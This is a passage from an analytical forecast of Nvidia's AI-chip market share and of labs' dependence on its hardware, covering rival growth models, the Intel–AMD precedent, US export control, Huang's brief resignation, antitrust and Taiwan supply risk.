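Neither version separates training from inference. Broadcom's 24% is probably OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models, and excluding it would raise Nvidia's share from 39% to 51%.

The laboratories are also only part of the market. If they took half of all new capacity and Nvidia kept 62.5% of the other half, its overall share would be about 51%. Some of the capacity in these agreements will arrive late or not at all.

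Cembalest was already forecasting stronger competition in September 2024, when an Institutional Investor article (reposted by the blog climateerinvest, 2024) quoted him as saying "Competition is coming" and put Nvidia's share of the market for advanced AI chips at 90%. Two years later, Marketplace put the share at 70–90% and reported that it had been slipping for about a year, while Koh cites industry estimates of around 80%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that he was right about the direction and that the decline has been slow.

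In his report at that time, Cembalest argued that AI hardware would earn an adequate return only if its use shifted from training towards inference within 12 to 18 months. At OpenAI, at least, inference had reached about half of all compute by 2025. Customers can move inference to other chips without much trouble, so as its share grows, Nvidia could lose a good deal of the market before any laboratory stops needing Nvidia's GPUs for training.

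### What happens if rivals grow faster

A simple model turns growth rates into market shares. Let *r* be the yearly growth of rivals' shipments divided by the yearly growth of Nvidia's, so that *r* is 1.5 if Nvidia doubles its output while its rivals triple theirs. Starting from 62.5%,

Nvidia's share after *t* years = 62.5 ÷ (62.5 + 37.5 × *rᵗ*)

| Growth ratio *r* | After one year | After two years | After three years |
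|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.1 | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 54% | 49% |
| 1.3 | 56% | 50% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 43% | 33% |

Epoch AI's estimates of computing power suggest a ratio, *r*, only slightly above 1. Nvidia's share of new shipments fell from 65.5% at the end of 2025 to 62.5% two quarters later, which gives an *r* of 1.3 a year. Starting one quarter earlier, when the share was about 64%, gives 1.1. An error of one percentage point in the starting share changes *r* by about 0.1. The share has also stayed at or above 58% since the start of 2025 with no clear trend, so these data can't rule out an *r* of exactly 1.

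Revenue gives a slightly higher estimate of *r*. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October 2026. Hindustan Times reports that AMD's data-centre revenue grew by 97%, which gives an *r* of 0.94. Broadcom's AI revenue more than tripled, so its *r* is above 1.4. The two rivals' combined quarterly revenue from these businesses rose from at most $9.9 billion to $25.2 billion, which gives a combined *r* of at least 1.2.

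Forecasts for the coming year suggest a slower change. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which begins at the end of January 2027. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has forecast revenue growth of more than 80% for 2027. In its investor note, 22V Research forecasts that Anthropic's TPU capacity will double from 2027 to 2028. Dividing each growth factor by Nvidia's 1.75 gives ratios of about 1.03 for AMD and 1.14 for Anthropic's TPU capacity, though the periods don't match exactly and the TPU forecast covers only one customer.

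The data support a ratio of between 1.0 and 1.3 for the rivals' annual growth factor divided by Nvidia's, and about 1.2 is a reasonable guess. At 1.2, Nvidia would fall below half of the market in early 2029. A ratio of 1.5 is possible for a year or two, since Broadcom has come close to it, but if Nvidia grew by 75%, its rivals together would have to grow 2.6-fold in the same year.

Nvidia's starting share is also uncertain. With a ratio of 1.2, its share would fall to 41% in three years if its true share in mid-2026 was 55%, and to 55% if it was 68%. Nvidia is likely to keep most of the market through 2027 and has about an even chance of still holding most of it in mid-2029.

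Rivals can grow only as fast as they get memory and packaging, and Nvidia has bought a great deal of both in advance. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October, and that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Of the total, $203 billion falls in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $26 billion later. Nvidia can still add to the later years, but for now the commitments are good evidence about the dependence in 2027 and weaker evidence about 2029.

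Nvidia also has room to cut prices. At a gross margin of 72%, a chip that sells for $100 costs Nvidia $28, so it could sell the chip for $80 and still have a 65% margin. In November, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, and Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, avoided a direct answer. Nvidia now plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028 to recover its rising costs. If customers pay more and keep ordering, that will be better evidence of dependence than Nvidia's market share.

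New competitors will hardly matter before 2030. OpenAI took more than three years to go from hiring its first chip engineers to large-scale production, and that was unusually fast. Meanwhile, Nvidia releases a new generation almost every year, and its largest cloud customers got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. But these long lead times don't protect Nvidia from Google, which has already designed its next chips and signed up customers.

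### How Intel lost its lead in servers

The closest precedent is Intel's loss of its near-monopoly in server processors. In 2017, when AMD launched its EPYC line, Intel sold about 99% of server processors based on x86, the standard design. By the end of 2024, AMD had about a quarter of that market, according to the market-research firm Mercury Research.

Intel's lead over AMD shrank from 99:1 to 3:1 in seven years, which in the model is an *r* of about 1.65 a year. Counting only from the end of 2019, when AMD already had about 5%, gives 1.45. Intel therefore faced a growth ratio of roughly 1.5 in its worst years as a server company, and it still sold three quarters of the processors at the end of them.

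Nvidia should lose ground more slowly than Intel did to AMD. Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process came years late, whereas Nvidia has its chips made by the same company as its rivals and has had no comparable failure. AMD's processors also ran the same programs as Intel's, so customers who switched had almost no code to port, and Nvidia's customers would have more.

In other ways, Nvidia is more vulnerable than Intel was. The server market grew slowly, so AMD had to win customers away from Intel. The AI chip market is growing so fast that a rival can gain share by filling new orders. Nvidia's biggest customers also design competing chips. Amazon competed with Intel in the same way through its Graviton processors, but those came late in Intel's contest with AMD, and counts of x86 chips exclude them.

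AMD's Opteron processors took about a quarter of the x86 server market between 2003 and 2006, but Intel won nearly all of it back over the following decade with better processors. One company's history is weak evidence, but AMD's current contracts with OpenAI and Meta do not guarantee that it will still be a serious supplier in 2030.

### Whether laboratories will still need Nvidia for training

Google has an in-house substitute for Nvidia's advanced GPUs, which it used to train Gemini. For a laboratory that wants to buy chips and install them itself, the main alternative is AMD's, and nobody has documented a frontier model trained on them. When Huang resigned, Anna Wu of Floodlines Research said that Nvidia's advanced GPUs "still have no real substitute in the market", according to Hindustan Times. Her claim is closer to the truth for such a laboratory than for Google.

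Anthropic has gone furthest in reducing its need for Nvidia, but it keeps signing contracts for Nvidia chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes one, first reported at about $35 billion. Lambda, a cloud company, will supply Anthropic with computing power from a site in Texas. Nvidia sells Lambda the chips, owns part of Lambda and holds the lease on the data centre. The developer, Hut 8, is building another data centre nearby to hold TPUs for Anthropic, and Google is guaranteeing some of the finance.

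The two Texas sites suggest that Anthropic wants as much computing power as it can get, from any supplier. A laboratory in that position needs Nvidia because other suppliers can't deliver enough, and it would need Nvidia less if memory and packaging became plentiful and those suppliers could deliver more. A laboratory whose code works only on Nvidia's chips would still need them even if other chips were plentiful. The training forecast is much more likely to hold for the second kind of laboratory, although AI-written kernels have begun to reduce that kind of dependence too.

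OpenAI will probably provide the clearest evidence, because its first Helios racks from AMD were due at the end of 2026, months before Anthropic's. If a laboratory takes half a year to make a large new cluster reliable, 100 days to train a model and a few months to tune it, a frontier model trained on AMD chips could appear around the end of 2027 at the earliest.

Smaller developers may depend on Nvidia for longer, because they rent whatever the smaller cloud companies have installed. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced a programme that supports those companies' credit in return for part of their cloud revenue. Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale* names the first two participants as Sharon AI, which is installing up to 40,000 GB300s, and Firmus, which plans a campus in Indonesia with up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs. Either site could host the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about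 29,000 chips of that speed in 8-bit arithmetic. However, both companies intend to divide their machines among many customers. Financial Express reports that Nvidia has since paused parts of the programme.

On this evidence, most laboratories other than Google and Anthropic will still need Nvidia for frontier training through 2027. The largest of them probably won't by 2029, because they have contracts for other chips and the engineers to use them. The training forecast could therefore prove wrong even while Nvidia still had half the market. Outsiders might not notice, because most laboratories don't disclose which chips they train on.

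### Whether one government can still control access

The American government's influence over Nvidia increased in November 2026. Nvidia's board took advice from senior government officials about whether Huang's return would endanger national security before it reinstated him as chief executive. It has also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and is recruiting a chief compliance officer, according to Business Today.

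The November export rule extends that influence to data centres abroad. Firmus is an Australian company, so its Indonesian campus probably needs an American licence for its GPUs.

However, controlling the sale of chips has not always been enough to control their use. According to JPMorgan's report, customers with Singapore addresses accounted for 8% of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls and 22% a few years later, after which Nvidia stopped publishing the figure. A billing address does not show where a chip ended up, and many multinational companies buy through Singapore for ordinary reasons. Still, the increase fits the other evidence that Chinese companies moved their computing to Southeast Asia.

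Huawei is the greater long-term threat to American control. Koh reports that Huawei has moved its next generation of chips, due in 2027, forward by several months, and that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That data centre could complete the example run in about 120 days if each chip performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the rating Huawei announced for the Ascend 950, and DeepSeek achieves 30% utilisation.

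DeepSeek intends to use the Ascend chips to run its models, and no one has shown that this many can work together on one training run. Frontier training compute is also growing 4.2-fold a year, so the leading labs will be training with more compute by the time the site is full. But a Chinese lab might then be able to train at a scale that export rules once treated as the frontier, and the US government could not prevent it.

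American control over AI chips will probably last through 2029 outside China, because Huawei can barely supply its own customers and every other large chip designer is American. In China, that control is already partial. It can delay Chinese laboratories and make their computing more expensive, but both effects will weaken as Huawei's output grows.

### Eleven days without Jensen Huang

Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. He had run the company since co-founding it in 1993. Mint reports that the stated reason was personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Kress took over temporarily, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later it voted unanimously to bring him back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. An inquiry continues into reports that a foreign intelligence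 operation had targeted him.

Shares in AMD and Broadcom rose on the news. On 11 November, the day before the resignation, Bernstein's analyst Stacy Rasgon had halved his price target for Nvidia to $200 and withdrawn his buy recommendation, according to dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Neutral'* (2026). He nevertheless expected no trouble in Nvidia's operations while the board looked for a successor. When Huang returned, Rasgon recommended the shares again but left his target at $200, according to dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Outperform'* (2026).

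Customers had little reason to react so fast, because laboratories order their computing power a year or more ahead and everything Nvidia delivered in those 11 days was already far along in production. Its record results of 17 November don't show the effect of the crisis either, because they cover a quarter that ended on 25 October. The only relevant figure from that day is the growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which Nvidia raised from about 70% to 75% while it had no permanent chief executive. Managers would have been unlikely to raise it if large customers had been cancelling orders, though they also had strong reasons to sound confident.

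The episode shows that Nvidia can keep shipping chips for a week and a half without its founder, but not whether another leader would choose the right chip designs or keep the best engineers. Harlan Sur, who covers the company for JPMorgan, expected a new leader's vision to become decisive only after two to three years, according to dpa-AFX's *JPMORGAN stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Overweight'* (2026). Michael Feldman of ClearBridge Investments pointed out that Nvidia's product plans for the next several years are largely public. A bad successor appointed in 2026 might therefore have done no visible damage until 2029 or later.

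Nvidia's financing of its customers could have changed much sooner. According to the JPMorgan report, Nvidia spent 58% of its operating cash flow over three quarters on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought new leaders were unlikely to be "as aggressive" as Huang. A cutback would have affected cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius first. Cembalest added that AMD and Broadcom could gain if Nvidia's ability to secure memory and silicon changed. A crisis at Nvidia could free supplies that its rivals are short of, and so reduce its market share even if nothing was wrong with its chips.

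### Antitrust action

Competition authorities have been interested in Nvidia for years. The Institutional Investor article of September 2024 mentions reports that the US Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia, though Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena. Nvidia's recent deals give them more to examine. Semafor's *Nvidia commits $90 billion to AI deals* quotes the Financial Times on one in which Nvidia would be "simultaneously acting as customer, supplier, and a prospective shareholder".

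Monopoly cases take a long time. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. At that pace, a case brought against Nvidia in 2027 would lead to remedies in 2032. Authorities can stop a takeover much faster. In December 2021, the Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later.

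The parties would also argue about how broadly to define the market. Nvidia has about 94% of GPU computing power but 62.5% of all AI computing power, so its lawyers would surely prefer the broader definition. Its share of that broader market may be even lower by the time of a trial.

A court could bar Nvidia from making its financing conditional on the use of its chips, which would mainly affect its market share. Or it could order Nvidia to open its software and chip-to-chip links to competitors, which would help laboratories train on other chips. Neither order would reduce the American government's control. But officials who find Nvidia convenient for enforcing export rules may be reluctant to weaken it.

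### A disruption in Taiwan

If a blockade or an earthquake stopped production at TSMC, Nvidia's share of new computing power would soon fall to almost nothing, because only Huawei would still be delivering chips in large numbers. Laboratories would keep the Nvidia chips they already had, and their dependence on those chips could peak just as the market forecast proved wrong.

The American government could no longer favour or punish anyone by granting or withholding new chips. It could still order cloud companies to cut off a user, and access to existing clusters would be worth far more than it is now.

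Nvidia's recent supply agreements offer limited protection against a disruption in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware lists new or newly disclosed agreements with two packaging companies, SPIL (for advanced packaging) and Amkor. SPIL is Taiwanese. Amkor is American and has factories in several countries, but it would still need finished silicon, most of which comes from Taiwan.

### What to watch

| By when | Forecast | Would make it less likely | Would make it more likely |
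|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | Control | The current Congress ends without the Senate passing the Remote Access Security Act | The Senate passes it |
| 17 February 2027 | Control | Foreign data centres go on serving Chinese companies after the 90-day deadline without licences | Their operators apply for licences or drop those customers |
| End of 2027 | Market | Epoch AI puts Nvidia below 55% for two quarters in a row | Nvidia's share rises above 65% as Rubin production grows |
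| End of January 2028 | Market | Nvidia misses its 75% growth forecast while Broadcom's AI revenue at least doubles | Nvidia raises its prices and meets the forecast |
| Mid-2028 | Training | OpenAI or Anthropic documents a leading model pretrained without Nvidia chips | AMD's Helios systems arrive late, or laboratories use them only for inference |
| End of 2028 | Control | DeepSeek publishes a technical report on pretraining a frontier model on Ascends | Its new models still carry traces of Nvidia hardware |
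| Mid-2029 | Training | Several laboratories without special ties to Google train frontier models on TPUs | Google and Anthropic still use nearly all TPUs themselves |

A single quarter's figure for Nvidia's market share will be weak evidence of a change in dependence, because anything between 55% and 68% is within the latest estimate's margin of error. Market share will also become a less reliable measure of dependence from late 2027, because OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will lower Nvidia's share without making OpenAI's training any less dependent on Nvidia.
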